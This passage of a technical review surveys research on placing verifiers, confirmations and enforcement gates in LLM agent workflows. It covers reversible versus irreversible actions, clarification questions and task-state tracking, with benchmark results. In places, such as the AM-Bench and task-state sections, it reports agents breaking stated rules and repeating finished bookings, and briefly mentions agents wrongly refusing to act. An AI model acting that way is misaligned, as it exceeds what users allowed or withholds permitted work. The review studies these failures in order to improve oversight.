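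In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) took failed attempts, replaced one step with a corrected version, and redid the later steps to see whether the task then succeeded. They counted a step as responsible for the failure if at least one of three proposed corrections led to success. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed attempts (42.7%), and in most of those only one or two steps were responsible. If this is typical, a single well-placed check could save many attempts.

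However, Bonagiri and colleagues reran the task only on their coding benchmark. For 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted that the corrected attempt would succeed. The model that proposed corrections could also use the fact that the attempt had failed, which a runtime verifier can't. The method did worst on hard search questions, where it repaired 21.9% of failures. Many of those attempts failed because the agent never found the information it needed, and correcting one step doesn't supply it.

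### Spending a limited number of checks

*Sherlock* uses its findings to set a rule for placing k checks. The final node gets the first check, the first node gets the second, and any remaining checks go to the middle nodes with the most incoming arrows. Suppose node A reads the request, B, C and D each research one part, E combines the results of B and C, and F combines D and E into the answer. With three checks, the rule picks F, A and E.

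The rule uses only the shape of the graph, so it also works on an untested workflow that the planner has just produced. A small trained model then chooses the kind of verifier for each selected node, weighing the expected gain in accuracy against the cost. Verifiers differ greatly in cost, and a more expensive one isn't always better.

Some checks reduce accuracy. On one set of tool-use tasks, the model got 65.8% right without verification. Accuracy fell to 39.7% when a specialised judge model read several attempts and wrote a consensus answer, but rose to 71.4% when the same judge only selected one of the attempts. *Sherlock* attributes the drop to the judge's training, which had made it worse at following formatting instructions.

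*Sherlock* reports an average accuracy gain of 18.3% over workflows without verification. Its verification also costs 26.0% less than that of AFlow, a method that uses Monte Carlo search to try many versions of a workflow and build on the promising ones. Only one comparison isolates the effect of placement. With the same budget and method of choosing verifiers, the paper's rule for placing checks led to higher final accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks.

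The overall gain of 18.3% is harder to interpret because several of the verifiers also improve the answer. Some generate additional answers or run debates between models, and one uses feedback from a 70-billion-parameter model to improve the work of an 8-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain probably comes from this extra computation and would appear even if the checks caught no errors.

### Carrying on while a check runs

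In *Sherlock*, as soon as a node finishes, its verifier starts in the background and the next nodes begin work on the unverified output (*speculative execution*). If the verifier confirms the output, the software keeps their results. If the verifier changes the output substantially, the software discards everything that depended on the old version and runs those nodes again with the new one (*rollback*).

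The price is work that the software later throws away. If the verifier leaves an output essentially unchanged with probability m, then:

expected waste = (1 − m) × (cost of running and checking the nodes that ran ahead)

With m = 0.8 and two nodes that each take 1 unit to run and 2 to check, the average waste is (1 − 0.8) × 2 × (1 + 2) = 1.2 units. The method is worthwhile when verifiers are slow and rarely change anything.

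The software also has to decide whether a change is substantial. For ordinary text and tool use, it measures how much the wording of the two versions overlaps. This measure was useless for code and maths, where a single changed character can matter, so for those tasks the software reruns the later nodes to be safe. Across three benchmarks, the average time until the last check finished fell by 22% to 49%.

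This works because the nodes produce only text, which the software can delete, but an airline agent that continues before its earlier steps are checked may already have sold someone a ticket.

### State-changing steps in customer service

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) study agents that alter records. On τ-bench's airline and shop tasks, state-changing actions make up only about 14% to 18% of steps.

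For each attempt, the researchers counted the actions that changed state and those that gathered information, then compared both counts with those in a successful reference trajectory. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each extra or missing action changes the odds of success. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 0.5 means the odds halve.

| Model | Tasks | Odds ratio per extra or missing state-changing action | Odds ratio per extra or missing information-gathering action |
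|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 (not significant) |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 0.35 | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Shop | 0.45 | 0.98 (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shop | 0.08 | 0.91 |

To see what this means, take a task on which GPT-5 would succeed 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. With one extra or missing state-changing action, an odds ratio of 0.13 cuts the chance of success to 34%. With one extra search, it would still be 79%. (The paper's summary gives the airline and shop ranges the wrong way round, so the table above follows its detailed results.)

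Most of this contrast could come from how τ-bench scores an attempt, so it may not be strong evidence for checking state-changing actions and little else. The benchmark scores only the final database. An extra cancellation or a missing booking nearly always leaves it different from the target, so the attempt fails almost by definition, whereas a redundant search doesn't change the database. The regression would therefore show a large contrast on τ-bench even if bad searches were the original cause of every failure.

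If the agent in the flight example misreads the booking date and wrongly refuses to cancel, it makes the expected number of lookups but neither the cancellation nor the new booking. In the regression, this attempt has two missing state-changing actions and no deviation in information gathering, although the error was in reading the date. More generally, a bad lookup does its damage mainly through the state-changing actions that follow. The regression holds the number of those actions fixed, so the estimate for lookups leaves out most of that damage.

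Counting actions also misses errors within them. If the agent cancels the wrong reservation, the number of cancellations is still right, so the attempt shows no deviation. A check before each state-changing action also can't prevent every failure that the regression detects, because an agent that wrongly refuses to act never proposes an action for the verifier to check.

### Confirmations and reminders

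Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard with three parts, which a second model carries out alongside the agent:

- Before a state-changing action, it describes the action in plain language and asks the user to confirm. The agent then goes ahead or revises its plan. This interrupts the user in about one turn in six.
- Also before such an action, it adds a short reminder of the relevant rules to the agent's context, because agents tend to lose track of instructions in a long conversation.
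- It divides the conversation into blocks, summarises them, and keeps only the blocks most relevant to the user's latest request.

On the original airline tasks, the success rate rose from 49.3% to 63.3% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 45.3% to 62.6% for GPT-5 and from 51.3% to 56.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the original shop tasks, Qwen3-Thinking gained 7.3 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 5.0, while GPT-5 lost 0.6.

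Cuadron and colleagues also tested the safeguard after correcting faulty tasks in τ-bench. The corrections raised GPT-5's success rate on the airline tasks from 45.3% to 78.9% without the safeguard, and adding the safeguard then raised it by only 3.1 points. Qwen3-Thinking still gained 19.7 points from the safeguard on the corrected airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 8.2 points on those tasks but lost 1.3 points on the corrected shop tasks.

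Many of these differences could be due to chance. The airline set has about 50 tasks and the shop set has 115, and each figure is an average of three runs. If the attempts were independent, a gain would have to exceed roughly ten points on the airline tasks, or seven on the shop tasks, to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Only Qwen3-Thinking's gains and GPT-5's gain on the original airline tasks are that large.

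Tests of the separate parts, with Qwen3-Thinking on the corrected tasks, gave these success rates:

| Safeguards | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 66.9% |
| Reminder | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| User confirmation | 68.7% | 80.5% |
| Both | 78.7% | 77.7% |

The reminder helped as much as the confirmation, although it is not a check, since nobody judges the agent's action. On the airline tasks, the two gains added up, possibly because the reminder and the confirmation catch different errors. A traveller can tell whether she wants a flight, but she may not know whether the airline's policy allows the change. On the shop tasks, using both was no better than using one. Cuadron and colleagues report no separate result for summarising the conversation.

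They could use only the reminder on SWE-bench Verified, which has no user to ask. Qwen3-Thinking's success there rose from 42.6% to 45.1%.

Claude Sonnet 4 played the user on τ-bench. It had the task's instructions, which described what the customer wanted, and was always available to answer, so it was probably a better verifier than many real customers would be. The experiment shows that this safeguard can help a model that often fails. But it didn't test confirmations at every step, or at the same number of randomly chosen steps, so it doesn't show that state-changing steps are the best place for them.

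### When no later step can correct the error

*Sherlock* puts checks at the end, at the beginning and where many results come together, while SABER puts them before any action that changes a record. Their tasks explain much of this difference. *Sherlock*'s reasoning and coding problems have no side effects, so a later step can remove an error by ignoring the bad result or working it out again. But a customer-service agent that has issued a refund can't undo it by reasoning again.

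Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, express this by separating an agent's context from the state of the world. Software can always return the context to an earlier point, but it can restore the world only if the actions since then allow it. They sort actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as a database query, and some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file. Others can only be compensated for, such as sending a mistaken email, which the agent can follow with a correction. The rest are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of some data. After an irreversible action, no planner or model, however good, can bring back every outcome that was possible before. This follows from the definitions rather than from an experiment, but the definitions cover what *Sherlock*'s tasks leave out.

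We can add the point to the earlier formula. Let q be the probability that a later step corrects an error without help, C the cost of that correction, and D the damage if the error stays. The loss that a check can prevent is then:

L = (1 − q)·D + q·C

A middle node in a reasoning task might have D = 100, C = 5 and q = 0.7, which makes L only 33.5. With the earlier example verifier and an error rate of 10%, a check gains just 0.16. If the action is irreversible, q is 0 and L is 100, so the same check gains 3.35. That is about 20 times as much, with the same error rate and the same verifier.

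An irreversible action in the middle of a task is like a final step, because no later step can correct it. It also often depends on many earlier steps. Whether to cancel the traveller's ticket depends on the booking date, the policy, her wishes and the seats available on the new flight, and cancelling makes an error about any of these permanent. A check just before the cancellation can still catch all of these errors, including misread lookups, but only if the verifier has the original records. If it has only the proposed command, it can't distinguish a cancellation based on the wrong date from a correct one.

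Early lookups can still be worth checking separately. If the agent opens the wrong customer's file, it may ask a dozen useless questions before it proposes any change, and a check on the proposed change comes too late to save that time. *Sherlock*'s result for first nodes is better evidence on this than SABER's regression, which can't detect such errors.

Some steps change a record but can still be undone. A coding agent constantly changes files, but it can usually restore them if it works on its own copy under version control. Its situation is closer to *Sherlock*'s than to an airline agent's until it publishes the code or runs it on live data. This fits the earlier result in which a coding agent did as well with checks only in its closing phase as with checks on every fifth step. Requiring confirmation for every file edit would mostly guard against errors that the agent can still fix.

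### How much an agent can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: that state was recorded in full, the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A log of every action can meet the first condition and still leave the agent unable to undo anything. A message to a customer fails the third as soon as the customer reads it, even if the agent then deletes it.

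Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. About 62% of the tools only read. Of the other 203, 115 are in the most severe class, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, he kept 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo. Some of the disagreement came from side effects such as notifications to other people. Tool developers' own hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive", can't simply replace the labels, because they led to a different class for 118 of 481 tools.

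An action's class can also change over time. *POLAR* (2026), a system that blocks risky tool calls, gives each action a reversibility score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse gets the full score. An action that the agent can only compensate for scores lower, depending on what the compensation fails to restore. If an action is reversible only under a condition, its score drops to zero once the condition no longer holds. An action that uses something up or affects outsiders always scores zero. If the traveller's new ticket is also basic economy, the agent can cancel it only within 24 hours of booking. A mistake in that booking therefore costs little if a verifier finds it the same evening, but much more if an end-of-week review finds it.

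A late correction is also harder when other people have worked on the same material. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed it. When the software restored the copy saved before the agent's edit, it also erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions saved both when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. Standard undo commands can also fail to restore everything. In the version-control program Git, the documented way of undoing a commit did not bring back a merge that had been in progress.

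When an agent can go back, it doesn't have to return to the start. Zhai and colleagues simulated users who changed their minds halfway through a task, in conflict with something the agent had already done. One method compensated for the earliest conflicting action and everything after it, then continued from there. It discarded 0.78 completed actions per run and scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality. Restarting from scratch discarded 11.41 actions and scored 3.17, but the difference in quality could be due to chance. An agent that knew the revised request from the beginning scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for the false start. The tools were simulated and a model gave the scores, but an agent faces a similar problem when a verifier finds an error after the agent has acted. It must then also go back past any misread lookup that led to the bad action, or it may repeat that action.

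Sometimes an agent can't tell whether an action went through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with tools that carry out an action but then report an error or a timeout. An airline agent whose booking request times out may send it again and buy two tickets. The paper proposes a small program that checks the actual records and lets the agent retry only if the booking isn't there. It reports that this improves reliability without changing the model. The check takes one lookup and little judgement, and it guards against an expensive error.

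Irreversible actions also limit how far an agent can continue before its verifier finishes. While the verifier checks the cancellation, the airline agent can look up baggage rules or compare seats, because it can discard the results if the verifier rejects the cancellation. On τ-bench, more than four fifths of steps are harmless in this way. But the agent has to wait for the verdict before making the next booking or refund.

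## Ambiguous decision points

Checking an irreversible action is worthwhile only if the agent might get it wrong. That risk is high at a decision point, where several actions look plausible and the choice affects the outcome. How much a verifier can help there depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

Sometimes the goal is clear, but the agent doesn't know which action will achieve it. For example, a coding agent may see two ways to fix a bug, only one of which works. An *uncertain action* like this has a right answer, and a verifier can help find it by running a test, predicting what each action will do, or giving a second opinion.

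With an *underspecified request*, the agent is able to do any of the things the user might want, but the request doesn't specify which one. A verifier can detect that this information is missing, but usually can't supply it.

When there is an *unclear standard*, people who know all the facts still disagree about what is right. An airline may allow refunds in "exceptional circumstances" without defining them, so its staff disagree about whether a sick dog counts. A verifier can only apply its own reading of the rule, and its detection rate is undefined because nobody has settled which refunds are errors. A human checker may let errors through for the same reason. Once the airline decides whether a sick dog counts, a verifier can apply that decision.

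### One customer, two credit cards

Cuadron and colleagues found tasks in τ-bench's shop setting in which the customer wants to "pay with the credit card" but has several cards on file. Suppose there are two, a Visa and a Mastercard, and nothing in the conversation or the shop's records shows which one the customer means. If the agent picks the Visa, it will be right half the time.

A verifier that reads the same transcript also has to guess. It is equally likely to flag the Visa whether the customer meant the Visa or the Mastercard, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. If it flags half of all choices and the agent switches cards after every flag, the agent corrects a wrong choice in a quarter of cases and abandons the right one in another quarter. It still charges the right card half the time. A larger model or a vote among several models wouldn't help, because the transcript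 doesn't show which card the customer meant.

The agent can settle the matter by asking the customer one question. If its best guess is right with probability p and a wrong choice causes a loss of L, a clear answer reduces the average loss by (1 − p)·L, before counting the trouble of asking. With p = 0.5 and L = 20, the reduction is 10. If the customer used the Visa for 19 of her last 20 orders, p may be about 0.95 and the reduction only 1, so the question may not be worth the interruption. A verifier that looked up those orders could help an agent that hadn't, because it would have information the agent lacked.

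The confirmations that Cuadron and colleagues tested can also catch the error, provided that the message names the card. If the user has only two cards, the agent can learn which one to charge from either answer to "Shall I charge your Visa?" But if the agent asks "Shall I charge your credit card?", the user will say yes even when the agent has picked the wrong one.

In the benchmark, even asking the customer may not resolve the ambiguity. If the simulated customer's instructions mention only "the credit card", the model playing the customer also has to guess which card is meant, while the target database may accept only one. Cuadron and colleagues treated such gaps as faults in the benchmark and clarified the tasks in their corrected version.

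### What agents gain from asking

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of an agent's questions by deleting information from the instructions for tasks that agents could already do, then running several attempts at each altered task. It calls a gap *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *benign* if agents reliably worked out the missing information, and *divergent* if the results varied. These categories are useful because asking about a benign gap interrupts the user unnecessarily.

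The agents then had a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The user answered questions about the deleted information and otherwise told the agent to use its own judgement. The table shows success rates on MCP-Atlas, a set of tool-use tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | One piece deleted | With questions | Two pieces deleted | With questions |
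|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

With full instructions, the same models solved 87% to 100% of the tasks. We can't infer much about ordinary requests from the size of the drop, because Pu and colleagues selected tasks that agents could solve with full instructions and made half of the altered versions outcome-critical. The recovery is more informative, although real users are slower to answer and don't always know what is missing. The percentages fit 38 tasks with one piece deleted and 62 with two, so the smallest gain in the table is only four tasks.

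Models also differ in how well they choose when to ask. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompting alone didn't solve this, as models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their solution is to train a model with two rewards, one for asking only when the query is ambiguous and one for asking useful questions. The second reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability a separate, fixed model assigns to the right answer. In the credit-card example, "Which card?" could raise it from 50% to nearly 100%, while "Could you tell me more about your payment?" might only get the reply "I'd like to use my credit card", which adds no new information.

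### Missing rules that agents don't ask about

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared gaps in a task's goal, context (such as which data to use) and constraints (what the agent may not do). They adapted 48 tasks, making each kind of information either ambiguous or absent. They ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools, for 20,160 runs in total.

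Unclear goals lowered the task completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context added the most tokens, about 66,600 per run. Unclear constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 points, but most of these agents broke a rule while doing the task, and the share of runs that followed the rules fell by 73.0 points.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing the result of each run that asked with the same agent's average result under full instructions. The estimated gain is therefore:

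gain = share of runs that ask × (success with full instructions − success without an answer, among those runs)

If an agent asks in 40% of runs, and answers would raise success in those runs from 10% to 80%, overall success would rise by 28 percentage points. This estimate optimistically assumes that one question gets all the missing information. Even so, it suggests that questions would mostly help agents finish their work and would not prevent most rule violations.

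One likely reason is that an agent has little cause to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. One variant of a scheduling task leaves out a ban on accessing certain material, but the scoring program still counts any access as a violation. Here a verifier with the full rules could be more useful than letting the agent ask questions, since it can stop a forbidden action even if the agent has no doubts about it.

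Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, but asking questions also helped more when information was missing. For goals, the estimated gain was large enough that, with questions, success was higher when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file". Agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail completely could make the gap easier to notice. "The credit card" is a similar phrase, because its ambiguity only becomes clear when you look at the customer's account.

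### Comparing alternatives in SWE-VERIFIER

A person who reports a software bug usually can't say which line of code to change, so a question won't help an agent that is unsure how to fix it. A verifier might, and *SWE-VERIFIER* tests this by comparing alternative actions before the agent runs one. It works like this:

1. The coding agent proposes an action, such as an edit or a test command.
2. A small model with 4 billion parameters reads the task, the history and the proposed action, and scores the action from 0 to 1. In the most successful version, it first writes a checklist for judging the action and then scores it in a separate call.
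3. If the score is high enough, the software runs the action.
4. If the score falls below a threshold, the software samples alternative actions from the agent, and the same small model scores those too.
5. The software runs the valid action with the highest score.

To train the small model, the researchers took 500 successful trajectories from two strong agents. At each step, they sampled five possible actions from weaker and stronger models, removed near-duplicates, and ran the rest. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions using the results as context. The small model was trained on about 30,000 of these scores to judge actions before they are run.

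The possible gain from comparing several proposed actions at a step is the difference between the best one's chance of success and that of the agent's usual action. Suppose half of the agent's proposals lead to success 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. A single proposal then has a 70% chance of success on average. Choosing the best of three with a perfect ranking raises the chance to 85%. If all the proposals led to success 70% of the time, comparing them would gain nothing, however unsure the agent was.

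The researchers tested the system on SWE-bench Verified with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent. Costs are relative to the agent without checks, and the ± figures show the spread between runs.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost | Steps with a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00× | 0% |
| Selective, checklist and score | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09× | 3.43% |
| Selective, score only | 76.93% ± 0.95 | 1.05× | 0.45% |
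| Selective, small model without training | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20× | 12.61% |
| Every step, small model without training | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26× | 100% |
| Every step, MiniMax judges its own proposals | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35× | 100% |
| Three full attempts, MiniMax chooses one | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50× | – |
| Three full attempts, oracle chooses one | 82.20% | 3.00× | – |

The figure of 3.43% covers only the steps at which the system compared alternatives. The small model scored the agent's first proposal at every step, and the researchers counted its running cost as zero. That may be nearly right for a model of this size on one's own hardware, but the system still checks every step with the small model and checks a few more thoroughly by comparing alternatives.

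The oracle's result shows that at least one of three attempts was right on 82.20% of tasks. But when MiniMax had to pick an attempt itself, it did hardly better than a single unchecked attempt, because it couldn't identify the right one.

### How reliable the gain is

The best version's gain of 1.73 points is about nine tasks out of 500, while the spread between unchecked runs is about seven tasks. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The researchers also chose the threshold for MiniMax using 202 of the same tasks, which may make the result look better than it is.

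A second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, provides a cleaner test because the researchers didn't tune the threshold for it. Its success rate rose from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost. By the same calculation, chance would produce a gain of that size about one time in twelve. All four selective versions beat the unchecked agent with both models, which is encouraging, but they are compared against the same few baseline runs. If those runs scored low by chance, all four versions would look good.

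The score-only version compared alternatives at 0.45% of steps. An attempt took about 47 steps, so this came to about 106 comparisons in 500 tasks, or roughly one for every five tasks. Its gain of 1.46 points is about seven more tasks solved. If that gain is real, about 7 in every 100 comparisons must have turned a failure into a success. That is believable if the lowest scores go to actions that would ruin an attempt. But the best version made more than seven times as many comparisons and solved only one or two more tasks than the score-only version.

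The evidence that constant comparison is wasteful is much stronger. Having MiniMax rank its own proposals at every step more than tripled the cost without any visible gain, and the result was similar with DeepSeek. On the 202-task subset, the agent solved 72.28% of tasks when the trained score-only verifier intervened at 0.47% of steps, 67.16% when it intervened at every step, and 68.48% without checks. Results on this subset vary by several points between runs, so the apparent harm from intervening at every step is uncertain. A possible reason is that the verifier was trained on clearly different actions, whereas one agent's proposals often differ only slightly.

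### Deciding that the task is finished

Before building the small verifier, the researchers had MiniMax compare five of its own proposals in different phases of the work. The earlier comparison of closing-phase checks with checks on every fifth step comes from this preliminary study.

| Steps with a comparison | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
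| Closing phase | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |
| Fixing phase | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| Testing phase | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97× |
| Exploration phase | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68× |
| All steps | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |

The closing phase begins when the agent believes it has solved the problem. Declaring the task finished is a decision point because the agent could submit its change, run more tests or look for the same bug elsewhere, and each option can look sensible. Submitting too early ends an attempt that the agent might still have rescued. A verifier also has more evidence in this phase than at any earlier stage, since it can read every edit and test result.

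*SWE-VERIFIER* describes a task in astropy, a software library for astronomers, to fix how the library reads units with repeated division signs. In all four attempts, MiniMax corrected the grammar, regenerated a file that depends on it, and saw the reported examples work. In two of them, it then tidied up and reverted or left out the regenerated file, so the code it submitted differed from the code it had tested, and failed. A program could catch this by rerunning the same tests on what the agent is about to submit, without judging whether the repair is good.

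This reasoning supports checking at the end much more strongly than the numbers do. Each setting with checks had only one run. Checking in the closing phase beat checking every step by three tasks and checking every fifth step by eight, which is within the usual variation between runs. The costs of checking by phase also leave out the 27-billion-parameter model that identified the phase. The study shows that a few comparisons can do about as well as many, but it can't show which phase is best.

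Only one setting stood out from the rest. When the researchers told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it for diverse alternatives, success fell to about 70%. The agent moved from exploring to fixing at different times than before and often finished in fewer steps. Asking for alternatives at every step seems to have disrupted the agent's work by creating choices it didn't need to make.

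### When the right next step is itself disputed

Tests can show whether a finished repair works, but there may be no agreed answer on which step should come next. In another of *SWE-VERIFIER*'s examples, a function wrongly classifies certain web addresses as Git instead of Mercurial, a rival version-control program. The researchers gave three versions of a judge model the same five candidate actions. The first saw only the actions, the second also saw their results, and the third saw both and wrote a checklist.

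The first judge chose an edit that fixed the reported addresses but, like the old code, classified unrecognisable ones as Git instead of reporting an error. The second chose an edit that fixed both problems but rejected valid GitHub addresses that don't end in ".git". The third chose to test the two reported addresses again before editing, which was also the researchers' reference answer. But the agent had already tested those addresses and seen both come out wrong, so the other judges reasonably rated the repeated test at about 0.2 for being redundant. The existing tests covered the faults in both edits, so the agent could have found either fault by running those tests next.

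When a step has more than one defensible answer, a verifier's accuracy partly measures its agreement with whoever wrote the reference answers. A team can avoid much of this problem by judging the outcome a few steps later, provided the agent can still undo the steps in between.

### Evidence for ranking at every step

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found gains from comparing candidate actions at every step. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 48.7% with one candidate to 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 49.8% to 51.4% and then 54.3%.

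Kwok and colleagues' verifier scores candidates more finely than an ordinary judge. A language model assigns a probability to every score it might write, and a judge normally reports only the most likely one. The verifier instead averages all the scores, weighted by probability. If one action has a 90% probability of scoring 5 out of 5 and another has 60%, with the remaining probability on 4, an ordinary judge would give both a 5. Their averages are 4.9 and 4.6, so the verifier ranks the first action higher. It also averages over repeated judgements and several criteria.

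Finer scoring can help when candidates are very similar. For one pair of complete attempts at a database task, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt in 12 of 100 trials and tied in the other 88. Settling those ties by coin toss would have brought the number of correct choices to about 56. Scoring with weighted averages on a 20-point scale favored the correct attempt 77 times, but it favored the wrong one 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did.

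The gains on τ-bench and Terminal-Bench don't necessarily contradict *SWE-VERIFIER*. The agents in Kwok and colleagues' tests failed about half of their tasks, twice the failure rate of MiniMax on SWE-bench Verified, so a verifier had more errors to prevent. The benchmarks and scoring methods also differed. Kwok and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for these figures, but success rose with the number of candidates on both benchmarks. They varied the number of candidates but not the share of steps at which the verifier intervened, so intervening at only a few steps might have achieved most of the same gain.

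Ranking may also help with underspecified requests. Among nine candidate actions for the credit-card purchase, some might charge a card and others might ask the customer which one to use. A verifier can rank asking highest without knowing which card the customer wants. But if the agent never proposes asking, the verifier can only choose among guesses about which card to charge.

### What should trigger a closer look

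*SWE-VERIFIER* looks for alternatives when an action gets a low score. For DeepSeek, the threshold was 0.2 on a scale where 0.5 means harmless but pointless. This trigger finds actions that look bad, so it is useful for uncertain actions but easily misses underspecified requests. For example, charging the Visa would probably score well because it is a valid way to complete the purchase.

Sampling the agent several times and looking for disagreement, as LEAD did on the checkers puzzle, would reveal the ambiguity if some samples chose the Visa and others the Mastercard, but not if the agent always picked the first card on the list.

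A third option is to have the agent report its own doubts. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent gives several uncertainty scores with every action. Some tasks are labeled by whether the request is underspecified, so researchers can compare the scores with the labels. A single confidence score wouldn't show whether the agent is unsure which command will work, which it can test, or unsure what the user wants, which it needs to ask about. However, the agent can't report doubt about an ambiguity it hasn't noticed, as when it overlooks the second card.

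*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds to τ-bench a component that asks a question only if the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. In its main example, the question follows a tool call that failed because information was missing. This works if the shop's software rejects an order without a card number, but if the agent fills in the wrong card, the payment goes through without an error.

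For the credit cards, a simple rule would be more dependable than any of these signals. Before each payment, a program can count the cards on file. If there is more than one and the customer hasn't said which to use, the program requires the agent to ask her. The program doesn't need to know which card she wants or how confident the agent is. But someone has to foresee the ambiguity and write the rule, which is realistic for payments in a shop but much less so for bug fixes, because a bug can be fixed in many ways.

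## Prerequisites and rules that a program can check

The card-counting rule works because the shop's records already contain the answer. Longer tasks have many rules like this. For example, the agent mustn't order equipment before the budget exists, book the same work twice, or carry out a step that the client has cancelled. A program can check all of these before each action if it keeps an accurate record of what has happened so far. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested whether showing an agent this record is enough, or whether software has to direct or block its actions.

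### A record of steps, prerequisites and status

In their main test, a simulated user gives the agent a plan for buying equipment. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, changes some prerequisites, and sometimes mentions a step that is already finished. Software outside the agent keeps a *task-state machine*, which records:

- the steps in the plan
- the prerequisites of each step
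- the status of each step: to do, blocked (a prerequisite is unfinished), done or cancelled
- any finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered the agent to repeat

A step counts as done only when the agent produces a valid receipt, which combines a code for that step with the number of the user's current work order. If the agent merely says it has finished, the step's status doesn't change.

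The right response to a request depends on the step's status. If the step is still to do, the agent should carry it out exactly once. If it is blocked, the agent should name the missing prerequisites, and if it is cancelled, the agent should decline the request. If it is done, the agent should say so and repeat it only if the user has ordered a repeat.

A program can apply these rules without judgement, but setting them up requires judgement from the agent's own model, which extracts the steps and prerequisites from the plan. At each request, a separate call to that model, the *matcher*, decides which step the user means and whether she is telling the agent to repeat it.

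### One episode with a trap

One episode with a ten-step plan includes these turns:

1. At turn 15, the user asks for the delivery's insurance certificate. The agent obtains it and books the work.
2. At turn 20, the user asks the agent to sort out the delivery insurance, with a new work-order number. This is the trap. The plan states that each step happens once unless the user explicitly orders a redo, so the agent should only confirm that the work is done.
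3. At turn 25, the user asks about the price negotiation, which the client has cancelled. The agent should decline.
4. At turn 37, the user reports a problem with the earlier insurance work and orders a redo. Now the agent should repeat it.

Zhang and colleagues ran this episode with Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, and passed the state to it in four ways:

- **Transcript.** The agent had only the plan and the conversation. At turn 20, it booked the insurance work again.
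- **Checklist.** The software added the exact status of every step to each message. The agent noted that the step was already marked as done, then booked it again anyway.
- **Directive.** The software added one line, which said that the step was done and the agent should not redo it. The agent obeyed.
- **Enforcement.** The agent got the same directive, and a program (the gate) stood ready to refuse any booking that broke the rules. The agent obeyed here too, so the gate had nothing to refuse.

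Only enforcement is the kind of binding check that Afoud and Wu require. The agent can ignore the directive, just as it can ignore the policy reminder in SABER.

### How much enforcement added

An episode counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step it should have and booked nothing else. The table shows success rates over 128 episodes with ten-step plans.

| How the state reaches the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
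|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

When Qwen3-235B wrote out its reasoning at each turn, the advantage of enforcement over the transcript shrank from 60 percentage points to 15, and none of the differences between neighbouring rows was statistically significant.

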